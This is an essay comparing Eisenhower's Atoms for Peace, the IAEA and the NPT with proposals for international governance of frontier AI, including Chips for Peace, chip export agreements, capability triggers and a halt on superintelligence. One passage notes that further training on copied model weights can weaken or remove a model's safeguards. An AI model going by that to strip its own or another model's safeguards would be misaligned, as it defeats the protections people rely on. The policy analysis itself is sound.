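# Atoms for Peace and civilian nuclear power as a precedent for AI as a commercial dual-use technology

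## What Atoms for Peace was and what is being compared

Atoms for Peace was a speech that President Dwight D. Eisenhower gave to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, and then the American program that grew out of it. The United States offered other countries reactors, fuel, training and technical information for civilian uses of nuclear energy. In return, the recipients promised not to use any of it for weapons and accepted some checks. In 1957 governments set up the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to promote peaceful nuclear energy worldwide and check that it stayed peaceful. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty then made this exchange of assistance for promises and checks close to a general rule.

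Nuclear energy is a dual-use technology, meaning it has both civilian uses and military or otherwise dangerous ones. Artificial intelligence is too, and people who want international rules for AI often cite the nuclear case. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, named the IAEA as a precedent before the US Senate in May 2023, as the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich recounts in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*.

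### How a reactor and a bomb share materials

Reactors and nuclear weapons both get their energy from fission. When a neutron splits a heavy nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and more neutrons, which split other nuclei. A reactor holds this chain reaction steady, while in a bomb it grows explosively within a tiny fraction of a second. Few materials can sustain such a reaction. The two most important for both reactors and weapons are uranium-235, used in the Hiroshima bomb, and plutonium-239, used in the Nagasaki bomb. The Union of Concerned Scientists calls the shortage of weapon-usable material the main constraint on building nuclear weapons (*Fissile Materials Basics*, 2009). Most nuclear controls therefore focus on this material.

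Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, a slightly heavier isotope, or form, of the element that cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. Enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, is difficult and expensive because the two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions and differ only slightly in mass. A typical power reactor runs on uranium enriched to between 3.5 and 5 percent. Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent is called low-enriched uranium (LEU), and uranium enriched to 20 percent or more is called highly enriched uranium (HEU). Weapons designers prefer 90 percent or more, although the Union of Concerned Scientists notes that all HEU could be used in a weapon, given enough material and skill. Enrichment poses a problem for policy because the operators of a commercial plant making reactor fuel can reconfigure it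 to make HEU.

Plutonium hardly exists in nature, but reactors make it. While the fuel burns, some of the uranium-238 captures neutrons and eventually turns into plutonium-239. This happens in an ordinary uranium-fuelled power reactor whether or not anyone wants the plutonium, which stays locked in the used fuel rods among intensely radioactive by-products. Extracting it takes a second industrial step called reprocessing. The Carnegie Endowment's *A Plutonium Primer* (2004) describes how operators dissolve the used rods in nitric acid and then separate the plutonium chemically. The chemistry is easier than enrichment because plutonium and uranium are different elements, but operators have to work by remote control behind heavy shielding because of the radiation.

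Enrichment and reprocessing are the two sensitive technologies, the civilian activities that yield material usable in weapons. Commercially, enrichment makes fresh fuel, and reprocessing recovers plutonium that can go back into a reactor. A country that runs a power station on imported fuel and sends the used fuel away has neither technology. The National Academies' *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* says that a country that develops either one to secure its fuel supply or manage its used fuel can also use it to make material for weapons.

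### From secrecy to the offer of 1953

Before Atoms for Peace, American policy was to restrict the spread of nuclear technology. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of nuclear energy at the United Nations, in a plan adapted from a government study known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. While the talks were still going on, Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which made the government the owner of all fissionable material in the country and banned its export. The Act also prohibited sharing information on industrial uses of atomic energy with other nations until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Its category of "restricted data" covered power production as well as bombs, and anyone who passed on such data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

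Secrecy did not preserve the American monopoly. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949 and a thermonuclear device in August 1953, and Britain also had the bomb. Peter Lavoy writes in the Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace* that Eisenhower dropped the policy of denial mainly because Moscow would soon be able to offer other countries peaceful nuclear help itself. In the *Atoms for Peace Speech*, Eisenhower (1953) told the General Assembly that the knowledge several nations now had would eventually reach others, "possibly all others".

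Eisenhower proposed that the governments "principally involved", which had to include the Soviet Union, make "joint contributions from their stockpiles of normal uranium and fissionable materials" to a new international agency. The agency would store and guard the material and, more importantly, allocate it to agriculture, medicine and above all electricity in "the power-starved areas of the world". Material in this pool would no longer be available for bombs, so the plan was supposed to shrink the arsenals while spreading the benefits of atomic energy. Eisenhower conceded that the first contributions would be small, but he presented it as an advantage that governments could start without first agreeing on a complete system of worldwide inspection, which they had spent years failing to do.

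Eisenhower did not say how anyone would keep the material from going back into weapons. The State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations*, a confidential draft from about 1956, says the speech made no explicit reference to safeguards (the accounting, monitoring and inspection of nuclear material) and calls the need for them "at least implicit". In April 1954 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, handed his American counterpart, John Foster Dulles, a memorandum with two technical objections. The first was that small contributions to a pool would not reduce the amount of material going into weapons. The second was that generating nuclear electricity on an industrial scale would produce more weapon material as a by-product, so spreading peaceful uses would increase the world's supply.

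Moscow had its own reasons for saying so, since it wanted a pledge against using nuclear weapons before it would discuss anything else, but it was right about by-product plutonium. Washington replied that ways could be devised to guard against diversion from power reactors, and that some peaceful uses did not involve weapons-grade material at all. By November the Soviet government had dropped its precondition and accepted the idea of a joint study. The safeguards Washington promised did not yet exist in working form, and judgments of Atoms for Peace still depend a good deal on how well governments later delivered them.

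### Why Washington made the offer

Fear of the arms race was a real motive. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 236th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records that in February 1955 Eisenhower told his advisers he would accept the abolition of nuclear weapons at once if someone could show him a foolproof way to do it, but had come to believe there was none. Given that view, it made sense to propose a modest scheme that might get the two sides talking. Eisenhower also oversaw a large military build-up. Two months before the speech he had approved a strategy that relied more heavily on nuclear weapons, and by Lavoy's count the American stockpile grew from 1,005 weapons at the start of his presidency to more than 20,000 at the end.

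Persuasion was also a motive, and officials discussed it openly among themselves. The State Department's draft history credits the speech with countering a successful Soviet propaganda campaign to ban nuclear weapons, and in the same passage cites a genuine humanitarian desire. At the February 1955 meeting Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador to the United Nations, said the speech had transformed attitudes there toward the United States, and that letting the Soviets even draw level in peaceful uses would be a terrible mistake. Dulles worried about what would happen if the offer turned out to be "a dud and a bluff". Robert Cutler, who briefed the council, called it "a cruel deception" to hold out cheap atomic power to countries without the technical base to use it. Eisenhower was unimpressed by that argument and wanted the program to go ahead vigorously. Röhrlich adds that the program was also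 meant to legitimise nuclear development despite its risks and turn public attention away from military uses of atomic energy.

Another aim was commercial and technological leadership. Eisenhower (1954), in his *Statement by the President Upon Signing the Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, welcomed a larger role for private industry in developing nuclear power. By 1955 the government had a formal list of six aims for the program, which a 1957 progress report repeats (the advocacy group ICAAD hosts a copy). American leadership comes first, followed by nuclear development in friendly countries, cohesion among them, forestalling the Soviets, and continued access to uranium and similar source materials. Preventing diversion to weapons comes last. The order is weak evidence of their priorities, but the list shows that officials wanted five other things from the same exports. Profit itself was a distant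 prospect, since officials did not expect American power reactors to compete on cost for a decade or more.

### From exports to a treaty

An international agency would take years to negotiate, so the United States started alone. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which Eisenhower signed on 30 August, allowed American companies to export nuclear technology and material to countries that promised not to use it for weapons. According to Lavoy, the rules "ordinarily" required buyers to send used fuel to American plants for chemical reprocessing, which would have kept them from doing it themselves. Buyers also had to set up accounting and inspection, and eventually to accept IAEA safeguards. The United States signed cooperation agreements with more than two dozen countries.

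Technical information spread faster than hardware, and a supplier that could stop shipping fuel could not withdraw a published paper. In August 1955 the United Nations held a conference in Geneva on peaceful uses of atomic energy. It was the largest meeting the UN had yet convened, with 1,428 participants and 1,067 papers by the IAEA's count. On the second day the American delegation handed over eight volumes of technical information, including details of six types of reactor. *Industrial Use of Atom*, a news report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, describes the other delegates as startled. Time's *The Atomic Future* quotes the American atomic energy commissioner Willard Libby as saying, "Now everybody feels he can talk freely." One volume of the United Nations' *Proceedings of the International Conference on the Peaceful Uses of Atomic Energy* (1956) has 771 pages on reactor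 technology and chemical processing, which includes the separation of plutonium.

The IAEA was established on 29 July 1957, when its Statute took effect, and held its first General Conference in Vienna that October. Article II of the Statute directs the agency to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its assistance does not further any military purpose. The agency therefore has to both promote the technology and police it. It never had the powers of ownership and punishment that the American plan of 1946 proposed for an international authority.

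The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT), which opened for signature on 1 July 1968, extended the exchange to all its members. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China count as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. They promise not to transfer nuclear weapons or help others acquire them. Every other member promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons (Article II) and to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities (Article III). In return, the non-weapon states get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and all parties pledge to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament (Article VI).

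Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" of all parties to develop, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, without discrimination, as long as they keep their promises about weapons. It also commits them to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Article III requires that safeguards not hamper members' economic or technological development. Article IV does not mention enrichment or reprocessing, and Röhrlich observes that most proliferation crises have centred on disagreements over where peaceful use ends and dangerous use begins. A member may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, and no clause obliges it to return what it obtained as a member.

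### The AI terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the current limit of capability. Its developer trains it on very large amounts of text, computer code and other data. The same model can write software, explain a scientific paper or work through a long task. A model that can help a program's owner find and repair a flaw can also help an intruder find it. Developers therefore add model safeguards, which are training, filters and access rules intended to stop the model from helping with dangerous tasks.

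The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and they are stored in computer files. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model and alter it, including by further training that weakens or removes its safeguards. Copying the files leaves the original in place. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, while others guard them as their most valuable secret.

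Compute means the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run models. Training a frontier model takes very large numbers of these chips and runs for weeks or months. Unlike weights, chips are physical objects that someone has to make, ship, house and power.

With hosted access, a customer uses a model without receiving its weights. The model runs on servers that its owner operates or rents, and the customer sends requests over the internet and gets back only the answers, as with ChatGPT. The owner can keep records, refuse some requests and close an account, but can't do any of this once a customer has a copy of the weights.

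### The comparison and three responses to it

Governments want to spread the benefits of nuclear technology and AI without spreading the dangers. In *Atoms for Peace Program*, William Potter asks how a policy can promote nuclear energy and prevent the spread of weapons capability if the materials and technology for both are "essentially the same". With AI, the product a company sells and the capability governments fear are largely the same model. A government or company that controls a frontier model can withhold it, release it freely or offer it on conditions, as Eisenhower did with reactors.

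Writers who compare AI with Atoms for Peace fall roughly into three groups. Some would repeat the bargain, offering other countries the benefits of AI in exchange for promises and inspection. Others see Atoms for Peace as a warning, because some countries that received civilian help used it to build weapons. A third group would drop the comparison, arguing that AI lacks the features that made nuclear controls possible.

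## The case for offering AI on the same terms

A country that cannot build frontier models has little reason to accept limits on them if it gets nothing in return. It would bear the burden of the rules while most of the profits went abroad. People who would repeat the Atoms for Peace bargain therefore want to offer access to AI in exchange for accepting the limits. They also argue that if suppliers keep the technology to themselves, a rival could make the offer instead, as Moscow might have in the 1950s and China might today.

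### Chips for Peace

Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) adapts the name of Eisenhower's program and draws loosely on the IAEA and the NPT. O'Keefe, who had previously worked at OpenAI, proposes that the United States and its democratic allies found the arrangement because they dominate the supply of AI chips. Most other states could join if they accepted three commitments.

The first commitment is to regulate frontier AI at home, to a common standard. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities before release, and models without any would fall outside the agreement. Governments would monitor the largest compute suppliers to find out who is building frontier models. The second commitment is to share the benefits. The countries that gain most from AI would have to fund programs for the others, especially in the Global South. Possible benefits include subsidised use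 of frontier models, help in adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training and cash. The third commitment is non-proliferation. Members would keep high-risk models away from non-members through export controls on chips and cloud computing, and through security rules that protect model weights from theft.

Each commitment makes up for a weakness in the others. Safety rules are a burden, so the shared benefits compensate the countries that adopt them. A country outside the agreement could still undercut the members by hosting developers under looser rules, so the members deny it the chips. Denying chips without sharing benefits would look like rich countries protecting their lead, so O'Keefe relies on the benefits to make the whole package legitimate. He considers sharing the gains a moral imperative and argues that it also serves American security, because a credible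 offer would give poorer countries an alternative to Chinese development programs.

### Why chips would take the place of uranium

A bargain like this needs something the supplier can withhold. In the nuclear case this was mainly fissile material, and for AI, O'Keefe proposes chips. Governments can stop chips at a border more easily than ideas or computer files, and few companies can make advanced chips. By O'Keefe's figures from 2024, the United States and its allies contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes 90 percent of advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build.

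Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that this bottleneck is tighter than the nuclear one. The main nuclear exporters coordinate their controls through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and each dual-use item on its list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three manufacturers. Chips also go out of date within years or even months, so a country that stockpiles them falls behind unless it can keep buying, which gives the supplier leverage long after the first delivery.

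O'Keefe concedes that AI chips are an imperfect match for highly enriched uranium (HEU), because they have far more harmless uses. Since a country can run nuclear power stations without HEU but needs chips to run AI services, losing access to chips is a heavier penalty and harder to justify against a country with peaceful intentions. Belfield would limit the damage by restricting only large quantities of the most advanced AI chips, which he and his co-authors estimate are about one in 400,000 of all chips.

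All of this assumes that frontier training will continue to need enormous concentrations of compute. Belfield thinks that by 2030 a single training run could use 10,000 times the computation that went into GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and draw five gigawatts of power. He accepts that his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, removed the need for facilities that large. Even if he is right about compute, today's frontier capabilities will not stay at the frontier. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that models from around the world, including open ones, will increasingly approach today's frontier and become widely available. If so, withholding chips only delays access to a given capability, and any benefit from the bargain has to come during that delay.

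### Recipients who take the benefits and leave

A government could join, collect compute and model weights, and then leave and keep them. The NPT's withdrawal clause creates the same problem, since a state can receive nuclear technology as a member and then withdraw. O'Keefe acknowledges the risk for AI and wants benefit-sharing to be "simultaneously empowering to recipient states and robust to their defection". He says the whole scheme may depend on inventing technical and political tools that achieve both, and he does not claim to have them.

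Some of the benefits O'Keefe lists are easier to withdraw than others. A supplier can cut off hosted access immediately, but engineers stay trained and a data centre stays built. The benefits that are easiest to withdraw also leave a country most dependent on the supplier, and O'Keefe wants recipients "in the driver's seat" when members decide what to share. He notes that some people in the Global South already feel that the IAEA's assistance programs fell short of their promises. They could see an offer of only revocable access as falling short in the same way.

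Enforcement is also uncertain. O'Keefe would have national governments regulate AI according to international standards. Experts from a central body would carry out inspections, members would review one another, and powerful states would use intelligence and diplomacy. A country that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of chips and models. He admits that nobody knows whether such checks can work at an acceptable cost, and that nuclear inspection took decades to develop. The plan also works best if private companies do most of the development and governments regulate them in good faith. Governments that build frontier models themselves, or see a national champion as a security asset, may be lenient with their own developers.

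China is trying to build a chip industry that does not rely on American or allied suppliers. His most damaging concession is that if it succeeds, Chips for Peace would be "seriously weakened" unless China joined. Other countries could buy China's chips, if they were good enough, instead of accepting anyone else's terms.

### An IAEA and an NPT for AI

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, would divide the work between two institutions. The first is an International AI Agency, which would write safety and security standards, monitor compliance, and promote research and access. Belfield takes this double mandate, to regulate and to promote, almost word for word from Article II of the IAEA Statute. The agency would check individual companies and data centres, as the IAEA checks nuclear facilities. Under a rival proposal, an international body would only certify that each country regulates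 its own companies properly.

He expects the agency to grow slowly out of the government institutes that already test AI models. They would first compare methods, then agree on standards, then try remote monitoring, and only later send inspectors into data centres. The IAEA also started small. Its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and it did not settle its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s.

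The second institution is a Secure Chips Agreement, which would help enforce the agency's standards. Article III of the NPT allows members to export nuclear material and specialised equipment to non-weapon states only under IAEA safeguards. Similarly, members of the chips agreement would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that complied with the agency's standards. A country that lost access could regain it by correcting the problem. Belfield expects the chip-producing states to enforce this out of self-interest, because none of them would want to supply a "compute haven" that undercut their own rules.

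He admits that the agreement would encourage smuggling and home-grown chip industries, and that countries left out could resent it as many resent the NPT's two classes of member. It could also antagonise China, although he points out that the American export controls introduced in 2022 already cut China off from advanced chips, and that his agreement would offer a way to regain access. He thinks the agency would probably begin with American allies and without China. That would leave the strongest rival developer outside the inspections, at least at first.

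Belfield answers three objections that critics had already raised to an IAEA for AI. One is that the major powers agreed on the nuclear danger in 1957 but do not agree on the danger of AI. Belfield replies that they already accept that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that testing each new generation of models will supply the missing evidence. Events have supported only part of this reply, because the United States did see a security problem but responded by restricting access on its own. In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily barred foreigners from using Anthropic's most powerful models, citing national security, according to The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026). Three months later President Trump told the United Nations that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI,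 Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

The next objection is that inspectors can count uranium but not software. Belfield agrees about the finished model but not about training, which he compares to enriching uranium in centrifuges. Both need costly equipment and a great deal of energy, so outsiders can detect and monitor them. This is a good answer for training, but it does not help once someone has copied the model's weights. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level at which a company can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders.

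Some critics also say that the IAEA has already failed. Belfield answers that most assessments find it remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and monitoring for violations. This is the least supported of his replies, since he cites only one review for it. Elsewhere he notes that 178 of the 193 UN member states belong to the agency. That membership shows that governments find the IAEA worth joining, which is encouraging for anyone designing a bargain, but it doesn't show that the agency kept civilian programs away from weapons.

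### Who is offering an exchange

O'Keefe and Belfield both propose giving countries chips or models in return for accepting limits. Most public calls for an "IAEA for AI" contain only the limits. OpenAI and several academics and political leaders called for such an agency in 2023, and Belfield judges that the idea had no substantive proposal behind it at the time. Altman was still tentative in February 2026, when he told a summit in New Delhi that the world "may need something like the IAEA" (quoted in Newswav).

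Altman went further in the Financial Times on 1 July 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes his plan for an American-led forum that "makes the technology available to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". This is a real exchange of access for restraint, and it came from a company that had access to give. The timing also helped make the offer meaningful, because Washington's order against Anthropic had just shown that foreign users could lose the best American models overnight. Altman said the forum could also restrain AI companies by guarding against commercial pressure to race. It remained unclear how the forum would enforce its rules, and analysts at the Brookings Institution argued the same week that the G7 governments should accept the industry's offer to help set standards only if the result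 was enforceable.

OpenAI's proposals in September left out the access. On 9 September Lehane called for mandatory safety rules in the United States and compatible standards abroad, including standards for when development should slow or stop. Two weeks later Altman addressed the UN Security Council. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the meeting as the council's first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Altman said that companies should not train models without a strong case that people could keep them under control. He asked for rapid reporting of incidents and for common standards so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for international standards at the meeting and wanted outside evaluators placed inside AI companies.

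Both men said their companies would slow down if they saw a danger, though ABC News noted that each company had released new models in the preceding week. Kampmark (2026), in *Waffling at the UN*, sees the speeches as a sales pitch, arguing that the worse the forecast, the more governments will feel they need the companies that make it. Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman later proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November. The companies' interest in the outcome is a reason to look closely at who would write and check the standards, but it does not make the standards a bad idea.

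Governments have mostly asked for oversight too. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists its aims as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The last aim relates to benefits, but the compact does not offer a share of them in return for accepting the other three.

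In the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and neither the United States nor China signed. Without the United States, the signatories could not offer much of an exchange, because the United States controls by law who may buy the leading chips and can bar foreigners from the leading American models.

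## The case that Atoms for Peace is a warning

Some critics think Atoms for Peace disproved an assumption behind plans to repeat the bargain, that a supplier can share the useful part of a technology and hold back the dangerous part. Leonard Weiss, a former US Senate staff member who worked on nuclear proliferation, wrote in *Atoms for Peace* (2003) that the program had accelerated the spread of nuclear weapons, and that the question had been settled for some time. If he is right, offering AI on similar terms could spread the danger those terms were meant to contain.

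### How civilian help becomes a weapons capability

The United States trained foreign scientists before it helped other countries build much. Within a year of Eisenhower's speech, it had begun teaching them at a new school at Argonne Laboratory and had declassified hundreds of studies, according to Lavoy's article for the Arms Control Association. Lavoy says Western exports sharply reduced the cost of serious nuclear research for dozens of countries. The exports also helped nuclear enthusiasts in those countries convince their leaders that reactors, and even enrichment and reprocessing plants, were feasible.

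In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries receiving peaceful nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programs and to succeed at them, especially if they also faced a security threat. Training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the risk, as did help with enrichment and reprocessing, so Fuhrmann concludes that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), published in the same journal, takes the opposite view.

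A supplier cannot take back a reactor or an engineer's training, so it is betting on how a country will behave for decades, possibly under a very different government. Fuhrmann's later book, as summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative, includes American aid to Iran, which was an ally when the aid began and an adversary after 1979. A country with no reason to want a bomb when it buys a reactor may also gain a reason later, if a neighbour starts to threaten it.

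The peaceful label makes preparations for a weapon hard to recognise. A government that wants plutonium for a bomb can place the same order as one that wants experience with reactors, and either can take offence at questions. In 1955 India's atomic energy chief, Homi Bhabha, asked for an American power reactor without the essential safeguards, which he called "more or less of an insult to India's peaceful intentions". American officials refused those terms, but according to Lavoy they never suspected that he wanted weapons.

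That September the physicist Isidor Rabi, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission's advisory committee, warned the State Department that without effective international controls even India "would go into the weapons business" once it had plutonium. Washington still enforced its export rules loosely. Fuhrmann's *Atomic Assistance* explains this by arguing that suppliers use nuclear aid to strengthen alliances, limit their adversaries' influence and get better access to oil. These goals depend on good relations with the customer, which gives officials a reason not to enforce the rules too strictly.

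This interest in continuing persisted after the first evidence of misuse. After India's nuclear test in 1974, the State Department admitted that American heavy water must have been in the reactor that made the plutonium, but said nobody could establish the plutonium's origin "conclusively", according to the Wisconsin Project's *Stopping the Indian Bomb*. Businesses also had a stake. Weiss argues that before its 1998 tests India took a calculated risk that Washington would not keep full sanctions in place for long, partly because American companies and their supporters in Congress disliked them. The full sanctions did not last long. In *The Curious Endurance of Atoms for Peace*, Henry Sokolski (2024) regards peaceful nuclear power as a political gambit from the start and asks why it continues.

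The plans for sharing AI could go wrong in similar ways. O'Keefe's list of benefits includes training and reserved computing capacity, which could help a recipient learn to build its own models. A government could obtain a model's weights for its health service and pass them to its military hackers. A company with many customers in that country would have a commercial reason not to investigate closely.

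### The plan of 1946

American officials had considered a different approach before Atoms for Peace. In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants how the world might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, a senior government administrator, chaired the group, which included Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory. The group wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. They began by trying to design an inspection system, but concluded unanimously that inspecting dangerous plants while countries continued to own them offered "no prospect of security".

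The consultants' reasoning was partly technical. Peaceful and military work shared most of the same steps, so inspectors would have to watch every stage from the mine onwards, not just look for bombs. A single enrichment plant of the kind then in use would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. Inspectors would also need to know as much as the operators, because they would not know what to look for if a factory worked on a principle they had never heard of. The consultants doubted that people with that knowledge would want a dreary policing job.

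They considered rivalry between countries a bigger problem. As long as governments ran plants they could use to make weapons, each would suspect the others of cheating, and that suspicion would itself be a reason to start a secret program.

In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would carry out the dangerous activities itself and leave the rest to countries and companies. The authority would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium. This was manageable because, as far as anyone knew, no chain reaction was possible without uranium. Inspection would become much simpler, since a country running its own uranium mine or enrichment plant would be breaking the rules whatever its stated purpose. The authority would do research as well as policing, so it could keep up with the technology.

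Bernard Baruch presented a modified version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, and his changes made it harder for Moscow to accept. He added penalties for minor breaches and wanted a new security council, in which no country had a veto, to deal with major ones. The United States would keep its nine bombs until the controls worked. The Soviet Union was already racing to build its own bomb and saw the plan as a way to preserve the American advantage. It also objected to foreign control over its economy. Its ambassador, Andrei Gromyko, insisted that the United States destroy its bombs first, and Washington refused. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Sophia Hatz, 2025) reviews studies that also attribute the plan's failure to Cold War tension, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. One concludes that rivals will not see an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's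 lead.

### Limits based on what a model can do

Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, also wrote a series of blog posts on Atoms for Peace with a co-author. They credit the program with helping to create the IAEA, but say it accelerated proliferation in some cases. They doubt that a "grand bargain" would work for AI, which has no obvious equivalent of weapons-grade material, so it is hard to say what a supplier should share or withhold. They add that nobody can yet reliably verify that an advanced model is safe, and that intense competition makes it hard for the leaders to promise convincingly to put safety first. Restricting chips, as O'Keefe and Belfield propose, could deepen the division between rival blocs and even provoke an arms race.

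They suggest limits on dangerous capabilities instead, such as "if-then commitments". The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) defines these as promises that if a model has a certain capability, certain protections must be in place. For instance, if tests showed that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, its developer would have to stop until it had the agreed protections. Development could continue as long as no model reached a trigger. The limits would apply to the leading countries as well as to latecomers, which would avoid one of the main complaints about the nuclear bargain.

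Testing is the weak point of capability triggers, because a trigger is only useful if the tests find the capability, and a developer in a race has a reason not to look very hard. Outside testers would need to understand a new model about as well as the people who built it, a difficulty the consultants of 1946 would have recognised.

### Owning the frontier or stopping it

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) revives the idea of international ownership. Under its "International Monopoly" model, a single body would control the resources needed to build the most advanced AI, and countries would share the benefits under agreed rules. The body would probably have to control the supply of advanced chips, as the authority proposed in 1946 would have controlled uranium. Inspectors would only have to make sure that nobody outside the body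 had enough compute to build such a system, without working out what each national data centre was training.

The most obvious objection is that whoever captured this body would gain enormous power. Emery-Xu and his co-authors suggest some protections, such as requiring several governments to approve each training run with a digital key, or putting the data centres where any major power could destroy them. They accept that poorer countries would still hesitate to trust the arrangement. Better algorithms could undermine it, as they could undermine Belfield's chip controls. The three authors think it is too soon to tell whether this is the best option, and that a regime modelled on the NPT may be a necessary foundation. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors observe in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that an international consortium to lead AI development, which they compare to the Baruch Plan,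 has attracted less interest from policymakers than a national project.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) makes the more drastic proposal that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt to advances in AI, possibly for decades. People would keep using the AI that already exists. The researchers, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, fear that AI much smarter than people at every mental task could cause human extinction.

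The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, and leave smaller runs alone. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, so the ban would cover a new training run of that size. Governments would find existing AI chips, move them into monitored facilities and track new ones from the factory. Monitors would then check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. The agreement would also prohibit research that brought superintelligence closer, because better algorithms can produce a more capable model from the same amount of computation.

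Unlike the NPT, this agreement would restrict the most powerful countries along with everyone else. But it would leave the chips in national or private hands and depend on inspection, the arrangement the consultants of 1946 rejected. Emery-Xu and his co-authors partly answer this objection by arguing that inspectors can enforce a ban on all computation above a certain size more easily than a rule that separates acceptable from unacceptable uses. This helps with training runs, but not much with the research ban. Scher's group would check that ban through interviews and whistleblowers, which resembles the questioning of scientists that the 1946 report expected people to resent.

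Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a halt would sacrifice useful technology, give up the American lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They also say the political will for it does not exist. Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear historical case of major powers agreeing to restrict the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are somewhat more hopeful about cooperation, because China does not yet seem to them intent on racing to superintelligence. However, President Trump's rejection of global AI regulation that September makes an early agreement unlikely. A halt would leave "existing" AI in use, and that AI will be more capable the longer the halt takes to arrange.

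### What refusing to share would have achieved

The main reply to the critics is that in 1953 the United States had no monopoly left to protect. In November 1945 the American, British and Canadian leaders declared that no single nation could have a monopoly of atomic weapons, and the Acheson-Lilienthal report noted that competent scientists throughout the world knew the principal findings. President Truman nevertheless insisted that the Soviets would "never" build a bomb, as Emery-Xu and colleagues recount. The Soviet test of 1949 proved him wrong, and by 1953 Moscow was nearly able to offer nuclear help of its own. Lavoy adds that other suppliers went on to impose weaker conditions than the United States did. If Washington had refused to sell, many countries could have bought from those suppliers instead.

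Lavoy therefore finds Weiss's verdict "correct but somewhat incomplete". He agrees that American help made it easier for India and Pakistan to build the bomb. But he notes that Atoms for Peace also produced the IAEA and the idea of safeguards. He says tools that began with the program were used to detect and defeat attempts to divert civilian technology in Argentina, Brazil, Taiwan and South Korea.

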